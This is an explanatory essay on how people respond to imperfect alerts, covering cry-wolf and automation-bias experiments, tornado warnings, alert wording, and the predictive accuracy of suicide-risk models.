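*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms damage only compliance. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group of eight had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these two alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the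 40 failures.

When a true alarm sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond, against 0.41 seconds with the perfect system and 0.37 with the one that missed failures. The gap between the first two is very large, about 1.8 standard deviations, though this estimate is imprecise because each group had only eight students. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds, so the false-alarm-prone system made people slower than having no system, even though its PPV of 56% is much higher than most rare-event systems achieve.

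False alarms also reduced reliance. Before any alarm or failure in a trial, students with the false-alarm-prone system had tracking errors more than 80% larger than those of students with a perfect alarm or none. They were apparently watching the gauge when they could have left it to the alarm, which never missed a failure. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones and also found that false alarms drew their attention towards the raw data. Misses, by contrast, did not reduce compliance in Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

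The cause of the extra watching is uncertain. The false-alarm-prone system sounded 72 times and the miss-prone one 8 times, so the interruptions may have caused some of the harm. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, and might lead people to conclude that the system is generally unreliable.

Manzey and colleagues found no such damage to reliance, but their design could have masked it. They varied how common faults were, so the students who heard the most false alarms also had the fewest missed faults and the best reason to trust that no alarm meant no fault. The two results are compatible, and it is safer to assume that false alarms can reduce attention between alerts as well as during them.

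### Missing rare cases in plain sight

A reviewer can open every flagged case and still miss real ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on cluttered screens. People missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, 16% when one screen in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

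Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

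Reviewers of conversations or transactions read text more than they search images, but a similar effect seems to occur with text. In *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people demand before they say a target is present, rather than how well they can tell targets from other objects. The decision rule for thresholds predicts this for a reviewer who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But a missed suicide attempt or cancer is much worse than a needless second look, so a reviewer who minimises the number of mistakes will dismiss too many cases.

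Several of Wolfe and colleagues' attempts to correct this failed, but interrupting the search with short bursts of practice worked. During the practice, targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling screeners whether they spotted the weapons.

Inserting test cases can add little work. In the million-person example, adding 4,750 realistic test cases to the 50,750 flagged ones would raise the apparent share of real cases from 1.6% to 10% and increase the reading by about 9%. But if the test cases only make reviewers more willing to judge a case real, and no better at telling real cases from harmless ones, reviewers will also escalate more harmless cases. The miss rates from the tool experiment may not carry over to a queue of conversations.

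### Tuning out warnings and deferring to them

People can also stop noticing warnings simply because they have seen them before, even if every warning is true. This is called habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain imaging and eye tracking to measure people's attention to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, phone users also became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions that apps requested. Both declines were smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. Greater accuracy would reduce habituation mainly by lowering the number of warnings, whereas a cry-wolf effect should shrink as the share of true warnings rises.

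The opposite failure is to believe a wrong alert. Well before current AI systems, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) described over-reliance on automation as a known source of bad outcomes (*Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*). In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

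Flawed AI advice can mislead even physicians trained to use AI. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken such training diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85%, and those who received some deliberately flawed advice scored about 73%.

Obeying alerts without checking them is probably a bigger danger when the alerts are usually right. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students made the correct decision on 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but on only 82% when 70% were true. They checked the alarms when most were false, but often obeyed without checking when most were true. A second reviewer who sees only cases that a first reviewer has confirmed may be in the same position.

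### Tornado warnings

Weather forecasters measure false alarms with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of tornado warnings that are not followed by a tornado. It equals one minus the PPV and has been around 75% in the US.

A laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), suggests that a small change in the proportion of false alarms can matter. Participants decided whether to salt roads against ice. Those who received 38 false alarms among 56 recommendations (68%) followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions than those who received 29 among 45 (64%). The effect was moderate, and the 11 extra recommendations the first group received may have contributed to it. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both compliance and decisions.

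*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, adjusting for other influences on casualties. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer notice, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by issuing more warnings if that also meant more false alarms.

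The finding gained influence after the deadly tornadoes of 2011. Nearly 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, had been false, and the forecaster James Spann told The Christian Science Monitor that he had no doubt the false alarms had cost lives (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

But Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties, not on who took shelter. Deaths are also concentrated in very few storms. *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010), their wider analysis of the period, reports that only 347 of almost 21,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 accounted for half of all deaths. It also associates 16 to 20 minutes' notice with 57% more deaths than no warning. Longer notice is unlikely to cause that many extra deaths. It is more likely that the most dangerous storms are easier to forecast, in ways that the adjustments did not capture.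 Unmeasured differences between places could distort the false-alarm result too.

Surveys measure behaviour more directly. Trainor and colleagues (2015) compared residents' responses to tornado warnings with their counties' false alarm ratios. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to take protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But a county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents thought the ratio was. If people didn't know their warnings were unusually unreliable, conscious distrust can't easily explain why they responded less. Habit or some other difference between the counties might explain it.

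In contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. People who believed that more warnings were false took more protective action. False alarms are unlikely to have made them more careful. People who follow warnings closely may be more likely both to act on them and to notice when no tornado arrives. Both studies rely on people's own reports of what they did, so neither is conclusive. A cry-wolf effect from tornado warnings is plausible, but its size is unknown.

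### Why the results differ

One difference is how often people receive warnings. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% heard two or three a minute. Sutter and Simmons's figures imply that the average US resident receives little more than one tornado warning a year, though people in the worst-affected states receive more. People therefore have much less opportunity to learn from tornado warnings or tire of them.

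The stakes also differ, because a student who ignored a true alarm lost two points, while someone who ignores a tornado warning could die. Sutter and Simmons estimate that the average warning takes up about $9 worth of each person's time, so when weighed against the risk of death, a high false alarm ratio can be quite tolerable. Across the whole population, though, the time spent under warnings was worth about $3 billion a year, far more than the $445 million at which they valued the deaths. People have more reason to hesitate when responding means evacuating a town or calling the police to a relative's home.

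People who have heard many false alarms may wait for confirmation instead of ignoring the next alert. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, the warning siren has gone off falsely many times. A resident told Nautilus that she would now probably wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Checking protected the students in Manzey and colleagues' study from the cry-wolf effect, but it took them eight seconds and the plant did not flood in that time, whereas a town below a dam could flood while residents wait.

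Later responses also depend on what people count as a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues found that the public's definitions vary widely. When a tornado passes five miles away, one household may think the warning was a mistake, while another may think they had a lucky escape. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more precautions after a near miss they saw as a disaster narrowly avoided, and fewer after one that seemed to show they were safe.

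A single false alarm usually does not reduce later responses if the public understands why it happened, according to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre. Explanation can also make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms, although they still tend to act less over time when a hazard has a high false alarm ratio.

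After a suicide-risk alert, a patient who comes to no harm may never have been in danger, or may have been helped by the clinician's call. Often nobody can tell which, and both cases look to the clinician like another false alarm. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can at least show people the track of a storm that missed them.

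## How wording and presentation change the response

Rewording an alert is usually quicker and cheaper than making it more accurate. In experiments, the wording and layout of a warning affect how likely people think the event is, how often they act and whether they act on the right warnings. Most participants were students playing games about factories, aircraft or the weather, and the events in these games were far more common than suicide attempts or fraud are in real life.

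### Graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm gives the same signal for a borderline case as for an obvious one. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a likelihood display, which uses several levels of alarm to show how probable the event is. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that this display helped people handle the alarms better when their other task was difficult, but did not improve their performance on that task.

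Later tests used the simulated chemical plant from Manzey and colleagues' experiments. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 students 100 containers to monitor while they also ordered chemicals. About 30 of the containers were faulty. Every student's system flagged 68 containers, but the number of alert levels varied:

- With one level, 43% of alerts were true.
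- With two levels, 88% of red alerts and 29% of yellow ones were true.
- With three levels, 88% of red alerts, 50% of amber ones and 18% of yellow ones were true.

The students learned these percentages before the main session and could not inspect the containers themselves.

| Alert levels | Alerts answered, of 68 | True alerts answered, of 29 (estimate) | False alerts answered, of 39 (estimate) |
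|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Two | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Three | 29 | 20 | 9 |

The estimates assume that students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, since they had no other way to tell them apart. Grading the alerts more than halved the needless repairs but did not significantly reduce the number of faults students missed.

Students who saw three levels of alert answered all 16 red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and only 1 of the 34 yellow ones. Ignoring the yellow alerts made sense in the game, because a needless repair lost them as many points as a missed fault. But the yellow alerts had a PPV of 18%, higher than that of many alerts about rare events. If a hospital adds a low level of alert for patients at slightly raised risk, staff may ignore it.

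The students with three levels may have been using them just as a stricter yes-or-no alarm. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding a yes-or-no alarm with a high threshold to the comparison. Both the three-level system and the stricter alarm helped students tell faulty containers from good ones better than a yes-or-no alarm with a low threshold did. Students with the stricter alarm also missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more than the other systems did. This is direct evidence that a higher threshold can lead people to act on more real events, at least when they can't check the alerts.

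Graded alarms can also make performance worse. Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. A middle level of alert for near misses did not help the pilots detect conflicts better. In the first experiment, their tracking errors were about 7% larger with the graded alerts, and they responded more slowly when tracking was difficult. In the second, which had more false alerts, graded alerts made the pilots less accurate when tracking was difficult. Interpreting an extra level takes attention, which a busy recipient may not have. With so few pilots, these effects are uncertain.

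### Stating the probability

Printing the probability is another way to separate weak alerts from strong ones. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, compared this with reducing the number of false alarms. In the road-salting game described earlier, salting cost $1,000 a night and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. For some students, a computer aid recommended salting at that threshold, and for others at 10%, 30% or 40%. Half of the advised groups also saw the chance of freezing.

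Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on students' trust, their compliance or the quality of their decisions. Showing the probability at the 20% threshold, however, cut the average expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 a night to $991, where the lowest possible was $920. Compared with students who received no advice, students made the choice the aid advised 11% more often without the probability and 20% more often with it. Trust also rose when the probability was shown, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

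This was a weak test of a higher threshold, because raising it from 20% to 30% only reduced the share of false alarms from 64% to 60%. Zirk and colleagues' results suggest that a larger change might have helped. Still, printing a probability is a sensible change to try first because it doesn't reduce sensitivity.

Probabilities also seem to work better than colours or verbal categories. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) asked 489 students to decide whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecast updates. Some students saw tornado watches and warnings, some saw green, yellow or orange bars, and others saw percentages. When the true chance of a tornado was 25% to 40%, students who saw colours overestimated it by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 34 for those who saw watches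 and warnings and 18 for those who saw percentages. Students who saw colours were also the most likely to confuse the chance of a tornado with its strength, although the instructions explained that colour showed only the chance.

The students with percentages made the best decisions, but their advantage over those with watches and warnings was small. They lost about 4 points more than they would have with the best possible choice, compared with nearly 7, in a game where sheltering meant losing at least 303 points. The advantage is still notable because the researchers had placed the boundaries between categories exactly where the best decision changed, so students could have played perfectly by sheltering whenever they saw a warning or an orange bar. A range such as "13% to 24%" worked about as well as a single figure, which is useful for alerts whose PPV is uncertain.

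### When a low number discourages action

People who see only a warning tend to overestimate the risk, so giving them the true figure can make them less likely to act. In Gulacsik and colleagues' experiment, students chose to shelter from 37% of storms when they saw watches and warnings, and from 26% when they saw percentages. Fields (2025), in *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, showed 347 people either traditional warnings or maps of tornado probability. The maps seemed more dramatic, but people who saw the traditional warnings had stronger intentions to take protective action.

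Acting less often helps if the extra responses were wasteful, but does harm if a small chance justifies action. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) reports both effects. When the warning area included every place with at least a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions where the chance was low and more where it was high. Overall, they did no better than people who saw a warning without probabilities. When the area included only places with at least about a 30% chance, probabilities improved decisions overall.

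Most alerts about rare events have a PPV well below 10%, the range in which showing the number alone is most likely to discourage a worthwhile response. Adding a recommendation may help. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a game in which people chose whether to pay to avoid a possible loss. Probabilities were better than firm recommendations at persuading people to depart from their usual choice when the forecast justified it, because the recommendations' false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Recommendations were better at persuading people to keep to their usual choice. Giving both captured most of the benefit of each.

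### Frequencies and relative risk

Natural frequencies, which are counts of people rather than percentages, make it much easier to work out a PPV, as in the colon cancer problem described earlier. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to divide the true alerts by all the alerts. Natural frequencies are useful for training recipients or explaining a system to managers.

An individual alert can state the PPV directly, so the recipient has nothing to calculate and the format matters less. In another version of the road-salting game, some students read that there was "a 20% chance" of freezing and others that it would freeze on "20 out of 100 days like this". Both groups also received advice, and both made better decisions than students who saw only the forecast temperature. Their results were similar, but only the group given frequencies trusted the forecasts significantly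 more than students without advice did. Frequencies also specify what the number counts, so "1 in 50 patients with records like this" is harder to misread than "2% risk".

The choice between absolute and relative risk has a much larger effect. If the average person's risk of an event is 1 in 10,000, "200 times the average risk" and "1 in 50" describe the same risk. *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* suggests giving the chance of rare, severe weather relative to its usual level, because the absolute chance is seldom high. The road-salting game tested this idea. On one night, 286 students had to decide whether to buy a special treatment against extreme cold, which was worth its price if the chance of such cold was about 17% or more. The table gives the share who bought it.

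| Chance of extreme cold | Saw the chance | Saw the odds relative to a typical night | Saw only the forecast temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (not worth buying) | 15% | 41% | 28% |
| 17% (just worth buying) | 17% | 65% | 38% |
| 24% (worth buying) | 18% | 91% | 74% |
| 31% (worth buying) | 29% | 91% | 83% |

Relative odds persuaded far more students to buy the treatment, both when it was worthwhile and when it was not. Absolute probabilities discouraged buying in both cases, and students who saw them were less likely to buy a worthwhile treatment than students who saw only the temperature. Each group had only about 24 students making one decision each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two formats is too large to be due to chance.

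Presenting relative risk seems dangerous for alerts that lead to a police visit, because it encourages people to act on very small probabilities. It is less harmful when the response is a phone call. Even then, a recipient who reads "200 times the average" may expect most alerts to be true and lose trust after the first 20 false ones.

### Reasons, next steps and advance notice

Giving the reason for an alert can help the recipient check it. Unlike a score of 97, a reason such as a recent emergency visit gives a clinician something to ask the patient about. Checking greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, and Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey's *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* also describes extra information for validating alarms as a known remedy for it.

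But a list of reasons doesn't give the recipient access to the data, and a plausible reason could make a false alert more convincing. Flawed advice from a language model misled even trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. An alert that quotes the message or record lets the recipient judge the evidence, which seems safer than a summary by the system that raised the alert.

The evidence for naming a specific next step is also mostly indirect. In one round of the road-salting experiments, the aid's instruction to salt or not to salt did not significantly improve students' decisions overall, but it reduced their errors from 41% to 35% on nights when the chance of freezing was close to the threshold. On these nights, a small chance of freezing justifies salting, but people are inclined to gamble. The instruction had little influence on other nights, and students followed it for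 an average of only three nights before they stopped. A next step therefore seems most useful when it is shown with a probability.

In the same round, some students read an advance warning that they would sometimes salt on nights when it did not freeze, and an explanation that this was worthwhile over time because the penalty for not salting was so large. Others read the mathematical rule. Neither explanation improved trust or decisions compared with the instruction alone. The follow-up study in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also found little evidence that explaining how risk determines a recommendation can replace stating the risk.

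These results don't rule out a benefit from telling recipients exactly how many alerts will be false. The students read that false alarms would happen "sometimes", when nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms. Someone who expects 49 false alerts in 50 might be less discouraged by the first ten. *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, a systematic review, found that explaining why a forecast is uncertain can improve understanding, but that does not guarantee a better response.

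### Ranked lists instead of thresholds

When one team handles many cases, software can rank them by score so that reviewers work down a list instead of answering separate alerts. They start with the highest score and stop when further checking no longer seems worthwhile. This helps only if cases with higher scores are more likely to be real problems. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery and asked experts to judge 222 of the alerts. The experts judged 25% to 66% of them to be true, depending on the type of decision and the strength of the signal, with the highest figure for the most unusual decisions.

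*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University switched from alerts to ranking. The group checks up to five million public health data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. Its statistical methods produced tens of thousands of alerts daily. Reviewers gave up on them and went back to inspecting the data by hand, often guided by what they had heard on the news. As a result, they missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

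There were too many alerts, and they all looked equally important. When reviewers found nothing interesting in the ones they opened, they couldn't tell whether it was a calm day or the threshold was wrong. The new system ranks data by how far they differ from what reviewers would expect, and lets reviewers compare a surprising figure with those from neighbouring regions.

During a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand. They recorded up to 49 in a session, compared with one or two before. However, the baseline was manual inspection, not a well-tuned alert system. Only three reviewers took part, and the researchers introduced changes one after another without randomising them. The researchers had also tried a basic ranked list with few other features. Reviewers were about five times as fast with the full system, so the list must account for roughly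 a tenfold gain over manual inspection and the improved display for the rest.

Ranking lets reviewers see the likeliest cases first and adjust how much they review each day. It does not make any case more likely to be real, since the top 100 cases are the same ones that a threshold producing 100 alerts would select. Reviewers may also stop because they are tired rather than because the remaining cases are not worth checking, so a team still needs a minimum score above which someone must look at every case.

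A ranked list is also passive, since people see it only when they open it (a trial in Nashville compared passive and interruptive suicide-risk alerts). It suits work that can wait a few hours, but not emergencies. It also doesn't help a parent or trusted contact who receives an alert about one person and has no other cases to compare it with.

### One alert in two versions

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 1 in 50 chance of attempting suicide within 30 days, and the average risk is 1 in 10,000. A typical alert might appear on a red background and read:

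> HIGH SUICIDE RISK. This patient's risk is 200 times the average. Please review.

A rewritten version, in plain black text, might read:

> About 1 in 50 patients with records like this one attempt suicide within 30 days. Most do not. Please ask about suicidal thoughts at today's visit. Reasons for this alert: emergency visit for self-harm last month; two missed appointments since.

The table separates the changes that experiments support from those that are only plausible. The experiments tested these features in games, not in clinics.

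| Change | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A number instead of "high" | Experimental | More accurate estimates and better decisions, but fewer responses |
| Absolute instead of relative risk | Experimental, with a cost | Fewer needless responses, but also fewer needed ones |
| A recommended action beside the number | Experimental | The combination captured most of the benefits of each |
| No colour coding | Experimental | Colours inflated estimates and suggested severity |
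| "1 in 50" instead of "2%" | Plausible | Decisions were similar, but the wording shows what the number counts |
| A stated event and period | Plausible | The number has no clear meaning without them |
| Reasons the clinician can check | Plausible | Access to the underlying data reduced the cry-wolf effect |
| "Most do not" | Plausible | A vaguer notice about false alarms had no effect |

The main danger of the rewritten alert is that a clinician will think 1 in 50 is too low to matter. Asking a patient about suicidal thoughts takes only a few minutes, so the threshold for asking, C / (C + B), is probably far below 2%. The clinician can't see that calculation, so the alert should include the recommendation as well as the number.

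## How accurate suicide-risk prediction is

An alert giving a patient's risk as 1 in 50 is accurate only if about 1 in 50 such patients later attempt suicide. Suicide-risk models rank patients fairly well, but few of the patients they flag attempt suicide soon afterwards, and the models usually miss more than half of those who do. Researchers broadly agree on these facts but disagree about whether the models are worth using.

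### From health records to a risk score

To build a model, researchers start with past patients whose outcomes they know. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020), Kessler, Bauer and colleagues studied 391,018 psychiatric admissions of US veterans and used a national index of deaths to identify 771 suicides in the year after discharge. They gathered thousands of possible predictors, including diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts and the bankruptcy rate in the patient's county. They then ran software on the 70% of cases with the earliest discharge dates to look for combinations of predictors that distinguished the patients who died by suicide from the rest.

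The researchers tested the model on the other 30%, which they had not used to build it. Testing a flexible model on the data used to build it can overstate its accuracy, because the model may have fitted coincidences in that data. In the test, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 22% of the suicides within a year, and 1.2% of those patients died by suicide.

Some studies report accuracy that no clinic could reproduce. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes research that set the date of each prediction by counting back from a patient's first suicide attempt. A clinician can't do this because nobody knows in advance whether or when a patient will attempt suicide. Other studies compare a selected group of people who harmed themselves with a selected group who did not. In Spittal and colleagues' pooled results, models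 detected 82% of self-harm cases in studies of this kind, but only 46% in studies that followed whole populations of patients.

Even a well-designed test on past patients can show only how accurate a model is, not whether its alerts help patients, because nobody received an alert. For an alert to help, a clinician has to read it and offer effective care that the patient would not have received anyway. If an alert did lead a clinician to prevent an attempt, it would count as a false alarm and make the model look less accurate.

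### The 2019 review and its successors

The current dispute began with *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed 64 models from 17 studies covering more than 14 million people in five countries. Most models had good overall accuracy, at 0.80 or higher, according to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*. But the clinical resource SMI Adviser reports that most had a positive predictive value (PPV) below 1% for suicide deaths.

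Belsher and colleagues also simulated the use of such models across large health systems. HCPLive's report on the review gives an error rate of up to 99% for organisations such as the US Department of Veterans Affairs. This must be the error rate among flagged patients, since a model that never flagged anyone would be right about more than 99% of all patients.

Simon, Shortreed and Coley (2019), researchers at Kaiser Permanente in Washington State, responded with a letter in the same journal. Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2019) replied at greater length in *Suicide prediction models*. They conceded that existing tools had little clinical value and might sometimes do more harm than good. But they argued that the tools should be judged by their net benefit for a specific clinical decision rather than by sensitivity and PPV, and that nobody could calculate net benefit properly without better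 evidence on how well preventive treatments work.

The debate continued in 2025, when two reviews were published within a month of each other. One, by Spittal and colleagues, pooled 53 studies containing 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. The table shows its results for studies that followed whole groups of patients.

| Event predicted | Base rate over a year | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
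|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.7% | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | 2.1% | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either | 1.6% | 46% | 93% | 9% |

These PPVs are somewhat generous because the base rates come from the studies themselves, many of which covered psychiatric patients, and because the reviewers used the longest time window when a study reported several. The reviewers still concluded that the models were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should receive treatment.

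They also judged the models no better than older risk questionnaires, but this comparison is less reliable. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) found PPVs of 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm with the older scales. Clinicians have mainly used those scales on people already in hospital after self-harm, whose base rate is high, so the PPVs can't show whether a questionnaire is more or less accurate than software used on ordinary outpatients.

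Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed 167 models and were more hopeful. Models tested on new data had a median AUC of 0.81, similar to that of models for heart and lung disease, so the reviewers called pessimism about suicide prediction "not evidence-based". But a model with a good AUC can still have a low PPV, so this result doesn't resolve the objection about PPV. They also found that only 8% of the models had been tested on outside data, and that every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias.

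The hopeful review singled out five models as performing well. One was OxMIS, and the other four came from a group led by Gregory Simon. But Simon's models for suicide death overestimated risk by a factor of two to four among the top 0.5% of scores, the ones that would trigger alerts under a strict threshold. Both reviews have authors who were already involved in this research. Seena Fazel, an author of the hopeful review, led the development of OxMIS, and the critical review shares four authors with the 2017 paper on the older scales.

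More sophisticated methods have made little difference so far. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared several methods for predicting suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health visit. Their AUCs were all between 0.846 and 0.858. With the threshold set at the top 1% of scores, the most elaborate method had a PPV of 11.1%, compared with 10.4% for the simplest.

### How many alerts a clinic would receive

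Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) developed a suicide-risk model in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*. In their data, mental health visits with the top 5% of scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts in the next 90 days. Kline-Simon and colleagues later tested the model on 1,408,683 visits by 254,779 Kaiser Permanente patients in Northern California and found nearly the same sensitivity, 41.3%. The PPV was 6.4%, about ten times the base rate. The AUC was 0.82, slightly below the original 0.85.

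The paper reports that 9,054 patients, or 0.6%, attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit. This base rate makes sense only as a share of visits, because 9,054 is 0.6% of the visits but 3.6% of the patients.

Half the patients made 11 or more visits, and if the software flags someone at six visits in the three months before an attempt, all six alerts count as true. The 6.4% is therefore the chance that a flagged visit is followed by an attempt within three months. The share of flagged patients who attempt suicide could be quite different.

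Repeat visits also account for most of the workload, as the next table shows. The brackets give the range for the middle half of weekdays.

| Threshold | Alerts per weekday, all visits | Alerts per weekday, first visits only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of scores | 162 (117–182) | 2 (0–4) |
| Top 1% | 14 (10–18) | 0 |
| Top 0.5% | 4 (2–6) | 0 |

Limiting repeat alerts could therefore cut the workload as much as a much stricter threshold would. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted reminders less often when more of them were repeats. If clinicians respond to these alerts the same way, limiting repeats would also help with alert fatigue. But a patient's risk can rise between visits, so a system that alerted only once could miss the visit that mattered most. A compromise would be to repeat the alert only after a fixed period or a marked rise in the score.

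The daily counts are lower than the percentiles suggest. The region averaged roughly 5,400 visits per weekday, so the top 1% would be about 54 alerts a day, not 14. Kline-Simon and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have taken the cut-off scores from the original model's data, where high scores could have been more common. A clinic that used one of the study's percentiles could receive several times as many alerts as it expected.

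### When the predicted risk is too high

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Walsh and colleagues ran a suicide-risk model on live records for 296 days without showing clinicians the results. It made 115,905 predictions about 77,973 patients as they arrived at the emergency department, the hospital or day surgery. This is a stricter test than one on old records, because the model could use only the information available at the time.

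The model's AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.80 in live use. By setting, the AUC was 0.84 in the general hospital, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54, little better than chance, in psychiatric care. Most psychiatric patients have the diagnoses and prescriptions that mark a patient as high-risk in other settings. Psychiatric staff may also have prevented some of the attempts that the model predicted.

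The predicted probabilities were also too high initially. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a 1% risk, about 1% have the event. The researchers had trained the model on 3,250 people who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not, so attempts made up 20% of the training cases. In live use, the hospital recorded an attempt within 30 days of about 0.1% of predictions. In the highest-risk group, every predicted risk was above 3.2%, but an attempt followed only 0.3% to 0.4% of the predictions. If a model overstated risk eightfold, its alert might read "1 in 50" when the true risk was 1 in 400.

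Walsh and colleagues used outcomes from the first five months to convert the scores into more realistic probabilities for the next five. A statistical test then no longer detected a significant mismatch between the probabilities and the recorded outcomes, but it could easily have missed a real mismatch because the whole study included only 129 recorded attempts. The hospital also had no record of attempts treated elsewhere, so the true risks were somewhat higher than they appeared.

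In the highest-risk group, the model made 271 predictions for every suicide attempt. The researchers defended this figure by comparing it with screening for unhealthy blood fats, which once required testing 418 people to prevent one cardiac death. The comparison is too favourable to the model because it equates finding an attempt with preventing a death. If a safety plan and phone calls prevented 17% of attempts, as Ross and colleagues assumed, staff would have to act on about 1,600 predictions to prevent one attempt.

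### Why REACH VET misses 98% of suicides

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, calculated the programme's risk scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of 6.28 million patients died by suicide within 30 days. The programme's threshold flagged patients with the top 0.1% of risk scores, about 6,276 people, of whom 3.4 died by suicide. The PPV was therefore 0.05%, and the threshold missed 98.1% of the suicides (the false negative rate).

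Both figures follow from two short formulas. Let the relative risk be the rate of suicide among flagged patients divided by the rate among all patients, which was about 19. Then:

PPV = base rate × relative risk

sensitivity = share of patients flagged × relative risk

A relative risk of 19 is respectable, but the monthly base rate and the share of people flagged were both tiny. The base rate was 0.00285%, so the flagged group's monthly risk of suicide was about 0.05%. Only 0.1% of people were flagged, so they accounted for 1.9% of suicides, and the remaining 98.1% occurred outside the flagged group.

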